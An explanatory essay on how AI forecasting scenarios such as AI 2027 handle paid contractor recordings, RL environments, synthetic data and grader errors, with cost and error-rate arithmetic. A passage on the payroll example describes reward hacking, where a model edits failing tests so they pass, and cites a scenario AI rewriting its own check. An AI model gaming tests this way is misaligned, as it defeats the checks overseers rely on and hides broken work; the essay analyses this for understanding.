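# Human data contractors and synthetic training environments in narrative AI scenarios

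## What these scenarios are and which training steps they describe

A narrative scenario is a dated, step-by-step story of how the development of artificial intelligence could go. Writers offer such stories as forecasts, as recommendations, or only as one possibility among several. The detailed ones that have appeared since 2025 mostly end in superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In these stories, AI companies need material to train their models, and part of it comes from data contractors, people who are paid, usually through a vendor, to produce or grade it. In some of the stories, models trained on this work then make their own training material, and soon afterwards AI does nearly all of the company's research.

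### The four main texts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 until it has superintelligence at the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI employee, wrote it with Scott Alexander (a blogger, who handled the prose), Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They published it on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. They say they aimed for predictive accuracy. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then kept writing what would happen next until they reached an ending, and then scrapped the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played run-throughs of the events) and feedback from more than 100 people. In the first ending, the company races ahead. They later wrote a second branch in which it slows down, and they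 recommend neither as a roadmap.

According to a note on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* website, 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for human-level general AI when they published, and their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and no other year more than 15%, considers 2027 the most likely year but still sees an 80% chance that such AI won't arrive then. The scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone is a system that does all the coding of an AI company's best engineer, faster and more cheaply. Lifland's median for that milestone was 2030, and in July 2025 the group revised its forecast and moved the median back by another year and a half.

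Through the end of 2026, AI 2027 mostly extrapolates existing trends in computing power, algorithmic improvement and benchmark scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research in the story, and the scenario describes this part as much less predictable. It considers it plausible that progress from a capable research engineer to a system better than all humans at everything would be about five times slower or faster than depicted. All the events relevant here that involve training data take place in this later period.

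While *AI 2027* tells one story with two endings, *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells five separate stories for policymakers. Its four authors work at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, and the paper is dated 10 July 2025. The Centre calls the scenarios "not predictive" in its account of the method. The team listed 25 factors that might shape AI's course, cut them to nine, and treated each as a yes-or-no switch, which makes 512 combinations. They discarded the combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and sorted the rest into about ten types, from which the five published stories come. Each story opens with a list of baseline assumptions.

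One of the 25 factors was whether developers get past the "data wall", the point at which they have used up the good text on the internet. The team left it out of the final nine and classed it as an upstream cause, because failing to get past the wall would probably stop companies from automating AI research. The stories therefore make different assumptions about it. In *The Plateau*, synthetic data (training material that models produce) turn out to be costly and ineffective. In *Take-off*, they are good enough for models to begin improving their own training.

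The third text, *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025), is much more modest. It sets out a "mainline" scenario that romeo wrote over three Sundays and posted to the forum LessWrong on 6 November 2025. He warns that it isn't very well researched and that some details no longer match his views. Side notes mark several of these details. In one, he drops the story's account of where robot training data come from and offers three alternatives, among them paying large numbers of people to do physical tasks while wearing cameras and sensors. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in 2032, after years in which companies compete for users because they lack usage data. The writer is probably the Romeo Dean of *AI 2027*, since he refers to himself as Romeo and quotes comments from "Daniel".

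The AI Futures Project introduces *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July 2026. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence until 2040; without their intervention, it would have come in 2030. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario assumes the government does what his group recommends, so the 2040 date is not a forecast. The 2030 date is closer to a forecast, though it is also part of the story.

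These four texts are not fully independent. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists six authors for the 2026 scenario, and four of them (Larsen, Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo) also wrote *AI 2027*. The Centre for Future Generations gathered informal feedback through contact with the *AI 2027* project and took early cues from Kokotajlo's 2021 story. Both groups also include a scene in which a human researcher proposes an idea and the AI replies that it has already tested it. Agreement between two of these scenarios on a training step is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasters.

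### One bug, three ways of learning to fix it

A small programming task can illustrate the training methods. Suppose a payroll program calculates hours worked by subtracting the clock-in time from the clock-out time. For a night shift from 22:00 to 06:00, it returns minus sixteen hours. The fix is to add 24 hours whenever the shift ends at an earlier clock time than it began. The project has twelve automatic tests, and the three that involve night shifts fail. A skilled programmer might need twenty minutes to find the fault, fix it and check the result.

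In the first method, the recorded demonstration, a contractor fixes the bug while software logs the work. The company or its vendor supplies the task. In *Take-off*, a story by Özcan and colleagues, the log contains screen activity, keystrokes and annotations. Training then makes each of the programmer's actions more probable given everything that came before it, by lowering the sum of −log p(aₜ | sₜ) over the steps of the recording, where sₜ is the situation at step t and aₜ is what the person did next. The human's work is the standard, and the model makes no attempts of its own, so the only grading is a reviewer's decision to accept or reject the contractor's recording.

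In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts the task itself. The company needs a training environment, which combines the task with a workspace and a grader. Here, these are an instruction to fix the night-shift totals, a copy of the payroll project with a terminal, and a program that runs the twelve tests and returns 1 if all pass and 0 otherwise. If the model makes sixteen attempts and four pass, the average score is 0.25. A common form of RL subtracts that average from each score, which gives each passing attempt a weight of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25, and adjusts the model towards the passing attempts and away from the failing ones. If all sixteen pass, or none does, every weight is zero and the attempts don't change the model. This is one reason companies need a steady supply of new tasks at the right difficulty. In this example, a person wrote the task and the tests, and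 a program grades the attempts.

Tests can't measure every quality of a repair. Judging whether the new code is readable, for example, takes a person or a second model with a written rubric. In *Take-off*, models rate each other's work this way even in "fuzzy" fields such as writing. Tests, people and models in this role are all called graders, or verifiers, and a model in training can fool any of them, which is called reward hacking. In another of their stories, Özcan and colleagues describe an AI that rewrites the test meant to check its answer. On the payroll task, a model could change the three failing tests so that they accept minus sixteen hours. All twelve tests would then pass, the grader would return 1, and training would push the model towards doing the same again.

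With synthetic data, an existing model also writes the tasks and the worked answers. It invents two hundred variations on the bug, such as shifts that span the change to summer time or breaks that straddle midnight, and writes several repairs for each. A program runs the tests, and the company discards the repairs that fail and trains on the rest much as if a contractor had recorded them. Kokotajlo and colleagues give this filtering, which engineers call rejection sampling, as one way OpenBrain cleans its synthetic data, and they cite DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 as real models whose makers used it. The grade comes from the tests. If the model wrote those too, a mistaken idea about how night shifts work can affect the task, the answer and the grade, with nothing in the process to catch it.

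In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain uses a repeating version of this called iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification means using far more computing power on a problem than usual, by letting the model think longer or running many copies in parallel, and keeping only the best results. Distillation means training the model to reach those results directly, with less computation. For the payroll bug, OpenBrain could run sixty-four long attempts, carefully select the best, and train the model until it gets the repair right on the first try. The improved model then becomes the starting point for the next round. Early versions of the method worked on mathematics and code, where results can be selected by comparing them with a clear right answer.

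The payroll bug is a small task, but the stories mostly concern long-horizon tasks, which take a skilled person many hours, days or longer. The usual measure of a model's ability on such tasks is its time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of twenty minutes succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person twenty minutes. The measure doesn't include how long the model itself runs.

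The AI Futures Project takes its figures from METR, a research organisation that measures AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete. The horizon for coding tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months from 2024 onward. Going from one hour to a 2,000-hour working year takes about eleven doublings, which is 44 months at the faster pace and 77 at the slower one. The project forecasts that AI will complete tasks that take people years, with 80% reliability, by March 2027 if the trend keeps speeding up.

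Longer tasks make all three methods less efficient. A contractor who records a three-week project delivers one recording for three weeks' pay, and an RL attempt at the same project may yield only one grade, at the end.

### The three steps in the plot

In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain is paying people billions of dollars in January 2027 (about $4 billion a year, according to a footnote) to record themselves solving long-horizon tasks. By March, three huge datacentres running copies of a model named Agent-2 are producing synthetic data. Its successor, Agent-3, is a superhuman coder, and the company uses it to build training environments for skills Agent-3 is still bad at, such as research taste, the ability to choose which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. In June, most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute usefully, though the best researchers still add something.

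The sequence has three steps and takes five months. First, people are paid to record tasks. Then models take over making the data and environments. Finally, human input stops mattering.

In January 2027, OpenBrain already uses synthetic data and near-continuous RL alongside the contractors' recordings, so the paid work is one source among several from the start. The people who stop mattering in June are OpenBrain's own researchers, not the contractors who made the recordings. The chapters from February to October 2027 never return to the contractors, so it is unclear when, or whether, the company stops paying them.

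*Take-off* describes a similar sequence that unfolds more slowly. Companies pay office workers for recorded workflows in 2025 and early 2026, and by then models already rate one another's outputs. But during 2026 the companies run short of data from messy real-world interactions and offer customers product discounts in exchange for it. Human researchers lose control of the work only around September 2027.

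Writers can include any of these steps in a story without arguing for it. Kokotajlo and colleagues do argue for when the superhuman coder arrives. They start from METR's trend, estimate the gap between METR's tasks and real work, and publish the details in a separate forecast. But they give no argument for the same story's claim that a tenth of Americans regard an AI as a close friend by July 2027. Özcan and colleagues take a third approach by stating their baseline assumptions at the top of each story.

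A scenario can reasonably assert things without arguing for them, since justifying every sentence would make it unreadable. The AI Futures Project defends its concreteness by saying that spelling out the whole picture exposes questions it would otherwise have missed. But the difference between asserting and arguing matters to anyone who wants to rely on the dates. If a scenario had a model start writing its own payroll tests in March, with nobody at the company reading them by May, the story would be coherent and might well happen. An argument for it would also have to include how often the model's tests are right, how anyone found that out, and what happens to the next model when they are wrong.

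## Paying people to record long tasks

*AI 2027* mentions the paid recordings in one sentence of its January 2027 chapter, where OpenBrain is training Agent-2. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project calculates their cost as $4 billion a year, based on roughly 20,000 full-time workers paid $100 an hour for 2,000 hours each. The footnote doesn't include an estimate of how much the recordings improve Agent-2.

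### What $4 billion buys

OpenBrain can probably afford the recordings. The AI Futures Project puts the company's 2026 compute costs at $40 billion and its revenue at $35 billion. The recordings would add a tenth to compute costs in 2026, and less than a tenth in 2027 if those costs keep growing.

Time limits the company more than money does. The 20,000 workers together put in 40 million hours a year, which the company can divide into many short tasks or a few long ones. The last column below shows the tasks they would finish by the end of February 2027, just before Agent-3 appears in the story, if everyone started on 1 January.

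| Length of each task | Recordings in a year | Cost of each | Finished after two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 5 million | $800 | about 830,000 |
| 40 hours | 1 million | $4,000 | about 170,000 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 20,000 | $200,000 | none |

Higher pay doesn't speed up the year-long tasks in the bottom row, because each one takes a year to record. Hiring another 20,000 people doubles the number of recordings but doesn't finish them any sooner. After two months each worker has put in about 333 hours, so the longest finished recording covers roughly eight weeks of work. Yet in the forecast behind the story, AIs succeed by March 2027 at software tasks that take people years.

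The passage doesn't say when OpenBrain started recording, so it could have started earlier. To have one-year recordings ready in March 2027, workers would have had to begin in March 2026. For two-year recordings, they would have had to begin in March 2025, a month before the scenario came out. The company could also split a project among ten people and finish 2,000 hours of work in five weeks. But that recording would show ten people coordinating, and it would leave out much of what makes a year-long project hard for one person, such as remembering in November why you rejected a design in February.

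So the story works only if what agents learn on shorter tasks carries over to much longer ones. In its chapter on early 2026, the AI Futures Project gives a reason to expect some of this, which is that people can usually split a day's work into smaller chunks. If a long task is only a series of short ones, an agent that is good at the short ones should be able to complete the long one.

A simple model shows roughly how reliable an agent would have to be. Suppose it makes fatal mistakes, meaning ones it neither notices nor repairs, at a constant rate of λ per hour of human-equivalent work. Its chance of finishing a task of T hours is then e^(−λT). To succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour tasks, it can make on average one fatal mistake every 36 hours or so. The same success rate on 2,000-hour tasks requires fatal mistakes to be 250 times rarer, or one about every 9,000 hours, which is about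 four and a half working years. This is only a rough estimate because real mistakes don't occur at a constant rate.

Shorter recordings could help agents learn to recover from mistakes. In a forty-hour recording, a programmer might choose a wrong approach on Tuesday, notice on Thursday and go back. An agent that learned to do the same would make fewer fatal mistakes on tasks of any length. But a forty-hour recording can't show the consequences of a decision if they appear four months later.

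The best evidence for carry-over is METR's trend. Time horizons kept doubling with whatever training data the companies had at the time, and METR could fit the trend without knowing which data were responsible. But extending the trend to year-long tasks assumes that companies will keep finding suitable data at each new length. The recordings are supposed to be part of how OpenBrain gets that data, so the trend can't be used as evidence that the recordings are enough. The AI Futures Project accepts that carry-over is incomplete for at least one skill. In its March 2027 chapter, research taste has proved hard to train because feedback takes longer to arrive and there is less data.

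### How the sum compares with real spending

In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. Barber and Denain cite that figure in a newsletter article for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They gathered information from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI companies, half in calls and half in writing.

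Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That rate comes to about $18 billion a year, and the $1 billion budget is a little under 6% of it. The comparison is loose, because the budget was discussed and not necessarily spent, and because the two periods only partly overlap. Anthropic also buys other kinds of human data, so a tenth of the computing bill is not an absurd guess for its total spending on human data.

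The same $4 billion would be a larger share of OpenAI's spending. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* puts the company's expected training costs at over $9 billion for 2025 and up to $19 billion for 2026. Four billion dollars is about a fifth of that $19 billion, which excludes the cost of serving customers, though OpenBrain's $40 billion presumably includes it.

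One large vendor's leaked accounts make the vendors' side of the market easier to compare with the footnote. Mercor began in 2023 as a recruiting tool and now supplies AI companies with professionals who produce training data and evaluate models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays figures from The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and roughly two-thirds went to the contractors. By June, revenue was running at $2 billion a year, and Mercor told investors to expect $2.8 billion by the end of December.

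That forecast is for almost the same date as the passage in *AI 2027*. If it holds, and if contractors still get two-thirds, Mercor will enter January 2027 paying them about $1.9 billion a year. At $100 an hour, that is nearly 19 million hours, or the work of about 9,300 full-time people, a little under half the size of OpenBrain's recording workforce. However, Mercor's people would be spread over many customers and every kind of work it sells. The whole market is bigger, since Surge AI, Scale AI, Handshake and Turing are in the same business. Still, a single company spending $4 billion on recordings alone would be buying more than Mercor expects to sell to all its customers. The footnote's total has held up fairly well for a guess from April 2025, but it looks doubtful that all of it would go on recordings.

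In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), Mercor's chief executive announces an investment that values the company at $20 billion and writes that more than five million experts in its network are getting paid to train AI models. Two-thirds of the first-half revenue is about $409 million, or $82 each for five million people over six months. Even allowing for growth in the second half of the year, most of that network can't be doing much paid work, so the five million figure isn't comparable to OpenBrain's 20,000 full-time staff.

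The footnote also doesn't specify whether $100 an hour is what the worker receives or what OpenBrain pays. If the worker receives $100 and OpenBrain hires through a vendor with Mercor's margins, OpenBrain pays about $150 an hour. Its $4 billion then buys 27 million hours instead of 40 million, from about 13,000 people. If OpenBrain pays $100, the worker gets about $67. That might be enough for an accountant, but possibly too little for the senior engineers whose work OpenBrain would most want to record.

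### Recordings, grades and environments

An AI company can pay people for recordings, grades or environments. For the payroll bug, a contractor could sell a recording of one repair, grades for the model's own attempts, or an environment that packages the task with its tests. The company can have the model try the task in that environment as often as it likes.

Spending has moved towards environments. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a speaker from Mercor says demand changed in the years around 2024. Low-paid crowd workers had mostly produced examples for models to copy, but companies now wanted software engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers to build evaluations and RL environments. Mercor sells both, so its account isn't neutral, but Barber and Denain found much the same from a wider group. Vendors that used to sell mostly human-labelled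 data now sell environments too. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted more than 35 companies founded to build them. Mercor itself bought one, Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. Grading also remains a large part of the work. In 茄子's description of Mercor, lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers spend their time judging models' answers.

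Some buyers still use an environment to record "gold trajectories", which are examples of a completed task that a person has checked, and then train a model to imitate them. One founder who sells environments told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how customers divide their use between gold trajectories and RL. Another founder said that companies behind the frontier lean more towards imitation, because a large RL system is difficult to build and adding examples to a training mix is easy. If that is right, OpenBrain doesn't fit the pattern well, because it pays for recordings even though it is the leader. OpenBrain also relies on RL, but the passage doesn't include the cost of paying the people who make the RL tasks.

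RL gets nothing from a task that the model always fails, so the people Barber and Denain questioned want tasks that a model already passes 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that can work reliably for a day might fail a three-month project every time, but a recording of a person finishing the project gives it at least one successful path to imitate. Imitation is also more practical where good examples are easy to get but a reliable grader is not. When no model can pass a task, the company can't tell whether the task is very hard or broken until a person has solved it without help, so the human attempt is useful even if no model trains on it.

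This is a decent argument for OpenBrain's choice, and including it would strengthen the scenario. The argument also creates an awkward trade-off, because recordings are most valuable for tasks far beyond what the model can do, and those recordings take the longest and cost the most.

For short tasks, the human cost of a recording is similar to that of an RL task. Most of the prices Barber and Denain heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task, though complex software engineering tasks rarely reached $20,000. At the footnote's wage of $100 an hour, $2,000 pays for twenty hours of an expert's time, and a recording of one working day costs $800. The software around an RL task can cost much more. SemiAnalysis puts a copy of an ordinary website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's sources mentioned about $300,000 for a good replica of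 a product like Slack, but hundreds of tasks can share one such replica. A customer who wants to be the only buyer pays four to five times as much.

Mechanize, which has a financial interest in expensive tasks, estimates the cost of training on a single task in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. A run of 64 attempts, each using 500,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), costs $480 at $15 per million tokens. Assuming five runs per task, the total is $2,400 for 320 attempts. Mechanize concludes that it makes no sense to save a few hundred dollars on a task if a bad one wastes thousands of dollars of computing.

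If an attempt at a months-long project used a hundred times as many tokens, training on it would cost $240,000 by the same arithmetic, which is more than the $200,000 it takes to record one person for a year. The factor of a hundred is only for illustration, and computing may well get cheaper. But if attempts at long tasks cost anything like that, paying a person to record a good one looks much less extravagant than it does for a payroll bug.

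### Getting real work on record

Finding 20,000 experts is probably the easy part. A founder told Barber and Denain that experts aren't that hard to find, but managing them and checking their work is difficult. A researcher at one of the newer AI companies worried about how to make sure contractors aren't simply using language models. If a contractor records a task while copying suggestions from a chatbot in another window, OpenBrain is paying $100 an hour for synthetic data.

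Longer tasks are also harder to check. A reviewer can run the tests on a day's programming in a few minutes, but a second expert might need weeks to understand a year-long project well enough to judge it. If review took just one hour for every ten recorded, the footnote's plan would need another 2,000 full-time experts and another $400 million a year. The money is affordable, but those 2,000 good engineers would spend all their working time reviewing other people's work.

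Recordings also miss what the worker thinks but doesn't write down. A programmer sees a total of minus sixteen hours, recognises a night shift and opens the right file, but the log shows only the file opening. A model trained to predict the next action from what is on the screen has to infer the reason, and in an unfamiliar program it may open the wrong file with equal confidence. A company can ask workers to explain their reasoning as they work, but this slows them down and works badly for things they do by habit. It can also keep the worker's wrong turns in the recording. If editors cut these out to make a clean example, the recording no longer shows the worker noticing and fixing mistakes, which long tasks depend on.

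Foody says professional work requires knowing both how to do a task and how a particular company does it, with its own systems, policies and standards. A freelancer solving an invented task at home can show only the first. To capture both, an AI company needs records of work that people did inside real firms, and by 2026 at least two large companies had tried to get them.

eWeek's *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* reports that OpenAI and the vendor Handshake AI have asked contractors to describe tasks from their current or previous jobs and upload the files they produced, such as spreadsheets, presentations and code repositories. Collecting finished work avoids the wait to record a long project as it happens. But the files mostly show the final product and few of the steps that led to it, although a code repository can include a history of changes. The files also may not be used for training.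 eWeek describes them as a human baseline to compare OpenAI's models with, while Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* says the company uses them for both training and evaluation. Both articles rely on the same Wired report, so they don't confirm each other.

The files often contain information that belongs to an employer or a client. OpenAI has contractors remove it themselves and provides a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help. Each contractor must therefore decide what a former employer would consider secret. Confidential details are also often what make a document realistic, so removing them works against the purpose of collecting the files.

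In April 2026 Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, a tool for recording its own staff. According to The Next Web, it captures mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on the work computers of employees in the United States. A spokesperson confirmed the plan in LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026). The initiative is the closest real counterpart to OpenBrain's programme, and in theory it is far cheaper. Meta already pays these people, so an extra hour of recording costs it almost nothing, and if the tool ran for a year it would capture year-long projects.

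In *AI 2027*, the recordings are for the longest and hardest work, but Meta wanted recordings of actions that take a second or two and that office workers no longer notice doing. *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Mathur, 2026) quotes the internal announcement, in which the company explained that its models were already good at research and coding but lacked basic skill with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

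The programme lasted about two months. At first employees could not opt out, and more than 1,800 of them signed a petition to end it. They feared that it would record passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that it would help to build their replacements. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* found staff anxious during a new round of layoffs. In June, Meta let employees pause the tracking for up to thirty minutes. Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the recorded data, including private conversations, and Meta halted the programme, as TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026) reported. In September it was still suspended but not cancelled.

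OpenBrain's contractors would have agreed to the recording and would be paid for it, and they could quit. But they would have less power to stop it than Meta's engineers had. *AI 2027* does not discuss what it is like to spend a year recording a job so that a machine can take it over, or whether the best people would agree to do it for $100 an hour.

Secrecy is a problem for the buyer too. In the story, only about 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can fully do, and Chinese spies have been inside the company for years. Yet 20,000 people outside that group would work from task lists that show which skills the company is trying to train. Barber and Denain name confidentiality as one reason AI companies have started to build more environments in-house. Real vendors are also targets. Meta paused its work with Mercor after a supply-chain attack in March 2026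 and, according to 茄子, had not resumed it by late July. OpenBrain could employ the 20,000 directly and apply its own security measures to them, but they would outnumber its existing staff several times over. The AI Futures Project compares OpenBrain's security in early 2026 to that of a company with about 3,000 people.

### How much a recording improves an agent

Meta has not said whether it trained any model on what it recorded, so its programme gives no evidence about whether training on such recordings works. A company could find out with a fairly simple experiment. It would train two copies of an agent with the same amount of computing, one on recordings of forty-hour tasks and the other by practising the same tasks with RL. It would then test both on projects that take people several months, longer than anything in the training material. Repeating the comparison with twice as many recordings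 would show the effect of spending more.

OpenBrain needs the skill to carry over to other tasks, so testing the agent on more forty-hour tasks would not be enough. Comparing it with an agent that had no extra training would not be informative either, since almost any practice might help. The result would also depend on the starting model. The recordings may add little if the model already completes some of the forty-hour tasks by itself, because RL can continue the training from there, but if it completes none, it could need the recordings to learn anything.

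The AI Futures Project gives no estimate of this effect alongside the passage, so a reader can't tell whether OpenBrain would have reached Agent-3 a week or a year later if it had spent $400 million on recordings instead of $4 billion.

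## Models that produce and judge their own training data

OpenBrain spends several times as much on having its own models write training data as it does on human contractors. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Romeo Dean estimates that the leading AI company spends $20 billion on computing in the first quarter of 2027 and uses 27% of it, or $5.4 billion, to generate synthetic data. The 20,000 contractors making recordings cost about $1 billion that quarter. Dean calls this part of the supplement a best guess, not an informed forecast.

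Each day, copies of Agent-2 produce data, OpenBrain grades and filters it, and training updates the model, which then produces the next day's data. By March, three datacentres generate data while two update the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Dean's shares are closer to even, at 27% for generating data and 30% for training, but the ratio doesn't affect anything later in the story.

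Generating data costs so much partly because OpenBrain throws most of it away. Dean guesses that in 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o had to write about sixteen tokens for each one worth keeping after search and grading. The operation's value depends on how well OpenBrain chooses what to keep, and a daily cycle leaves little time to notice a bad choice. If the filter lets through data that teaches a faulty habit one day, the model that writes the next day's data has already learned some of it.

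### Why the method worked for Go

Rejection sampling is the simple form of this filtering. Iterated distillation and amplification builds on it in repeated rounds. In each round, OpenBrain uses extra computing to get better answers, then trains a new model to produce them with less computing. A round helps only if the extra computing does improve the answers and the new model learns what made them better.

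The AI Futures Project gives AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as its example. A neural network can quickly suggest a decent move. A search that plays out many possible continuations finds a better move but takes much longer. Training the network to suggest the better move without searching makes it stronger, and a search that starts from a stronger network finds even better moves.

Go suits this method because the rules determine who won. Scoring a finished game takes almost no computation and is always accurate, however strong the players are. If the program finds a winning move that every expert dislikes, training will correctly reinforce it. Exact scoring also eventually made human examples unnecessary. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned from records of human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules and random play.

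Programming has some of the same advantages. When Agent-3 spends longer on a problem, uses tools or consults other AIs, it often finds a mistake or produces a new idea. According to the AI Futures Project, this gives the company a large supply of research attempts, each labelled as a success or a failure. A set of tests can supply the label for a program, but it is much less obvious what could supply it for a research attempt.

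### When the grader makes mistakes

If a model solves a hard programming task in 5% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of fifty independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A company that pays for fifty attempts can therefore get a correct solution far more often than it would from one, as long as it can tell which attempt succeeded.

A model that succeeds on only 5% of its attempts can still produce good training data if a perfect grader filters them. If the grader instead accepts 90% of good attempts and 10% of bad ones, much of the accepted data is bad. Fifty attempts contain on average 2.5 good ones and 47.5 bad ones, of which the grader accepts 2.25 and 4.75, so only about 32% of the accepted attempts are good.

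The grader multiplies the odds that an attempt is good by nine, which is 0.9 divided by 0.1. If the model already succeeds half the time, the odds go from 1:1 to 9:1, and 90% of the accepted attempts are good. At a 5% success rate, they go from 1:19 to 9:19, which is the 32% above. At 1%, only about 8% of the accepted attempts are good. The accepted data is therefore worst on the tasks that are hardest for the model, where it also has the most to learn. For 90% of the accepted attempts to be good at a 5% success rate, the grader could accept only about one in 190 bad attempts.

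Training with an imperfect grader can still be useful. A model that learned from the accepted attempts and reproduced them in the same proportions would go from 5% good work to 32%. The results of the next round depend on what kind of mistakes the grader makes.

If the grader's mistakes are random, a bad attempt has a 10% chance of passing each time, and the odds improve ninefold again in every round. But a grader may instead have a blind spot. Suppose a tenth of the bad attempts share a flaw it can't detect, so they always pass, and it rejects all the other bad attempts. The two graders perform identically in the first round but diverge after that, as the table shows for a model that reproduces the mix it was trained on.

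| Rounds of training | Random mistakes: good work | Random mistakes: passed by grader | Blind spot: good work | Blind spot: passed by grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 14% | 5% | 14% |
| 1 | 32% | 36% | 32% | 97% |
| 2 | 81% | 75% | 30% | 97% |
| 3 | 97% | 88% | 28% | 97% |

With the blind spot, training fills the data with attempts that have the flaw the grader misses. Good attempts then slowly become rarer, because the grader still rejects one in ten of them and none of the flawed ones. Yet the second model has a higher pass rate than the first in every round, so a company that looked only at pass rates would wrongly choose the second.

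Real graders probably make both kinds of mistake, and real training does more than reproduce a mix. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever scores well, so it can also produce flaws that weren't in the first batch. The table leaves these out and so understates the problem.

A second grader helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two independent graders with the error rates above would raise the share of good work in the first round from 32% to 81%. But a second copy of the same model is likely to have the same blind spot. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) allows for a similar problem in programming, a slowdown of up to 20% because its superhuman coders are copies of each other and can't ask a colleague with a different perspective. Shared blind spots probably do more harm in a grader than in a programmer, because tests can still catch a programmer's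 mistakes but a grader's mistakes go into the training data.

The company can find out which kind of grader it has by asking experts to check a sample of the accepted work. After two rounds, the experts could easily tell 81 good attempts out of 100 from 30. Checking short programming tasks takes little time. But in the story, people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one, so checking a hundred one-day attempts would take hundreds of days of expert time. OpenBrain has Agent-2 help with the supervision, and then has to trust Agent-2's judgement too.

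### One sentence about subjective work

Results in mathematics and code can be checked almost as objectively as a Go game can be scored, but the results of most other work can't. The AI Futures Project extends iterated distillation and amplification to this other work in a single sentence at the end of its explanation. It writes that by early 2027 models have become "sufficiently good at verifying more subjective things", such as the quality of a work product, so OpenBrain can use the method to improve them at many tasks.

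That claim lets OpenBrain extend this kind of training beyond proofs, puzzles and programs with tests to research plans, legal memos, product designs and most office work. But the scenario gives no error rate for these judgements and no trend that leads to them, though the same chapter does give a trend for the length of programming tasks.

The plot may well need this sentence as soon as Agent-3 appears, even though Agent-3 starts out as a superhuman coder and code has tests. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that much of a coder's work is also hard to grade, such as writing secure, clean code that faithfully captures what the scientist in charge of a project intended. A test can show that the payroll program handles night shifts, but not that the scientist will be happy with how someone organised a new training system. If OpenBrain's models can't judge that, Agent-3 might pass every test and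 still fall short of the company's best engineer.

In their supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland consider cases where a superhuman coder still lacks some of the skills it needs to become a superhuman AI researcher. In these cases, they expect OpenBrain to build tasks that teach those skills, such as replicating a paper or managing a team of coding agents. But they say it seems really hard to get ground truth for grading such tasks, and that this could be "a huge conceptual blocker".

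The supplement answers that the superhuman coder already exists by this point. Some of its own tasks were hard to grade, so the methods that worked for those may also work for research with minor adjustments. This is reasonable given the premise. But the supplement assumes from the start that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, so that arrival can't also be evidence that models will be able to grade such work by then.

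They give a 30% chance that the step to a superhuman researcher needs new science and not just more engineering. New science might be needed because judging whether research contributes to a field is too different from running tests for existing methods to work, or because the models learn too little from each example. The 30% covers both possibilities, so it isn't an estimate of how likely grading is to fail. If new science is needed, they guess that people working without AI help would take about five years, with a range of two to fifteen.

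Even that changes their dates only modestly. In their model, AI speeds up algorithmic progress fivefold at the start of this step and twenty-fivefold by the end, so five years of human work takes about half a year. Their median for the whole step is four months. The estimate assumes AI helps about as much with inventing a way to judge research as with other research. Most of the fivefold speed-up comes from coding faster, wasting less computing and running more focused experiments. If a judge must recognise which ideas will turn out to matter, testing the judge may involve waiting to see which ones do, and faster coding shortens only part of that wait.

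One of their suggestions needs no judge. A model could predict the result of an experiment before anyone runs it, then be graded on the actual result. Like a game of Go, an experiment has a definite outcome, though getting it costs much more. This method also covers only part of research taste, because a model could become very good at predicting results without knowing which experiments are worth running.

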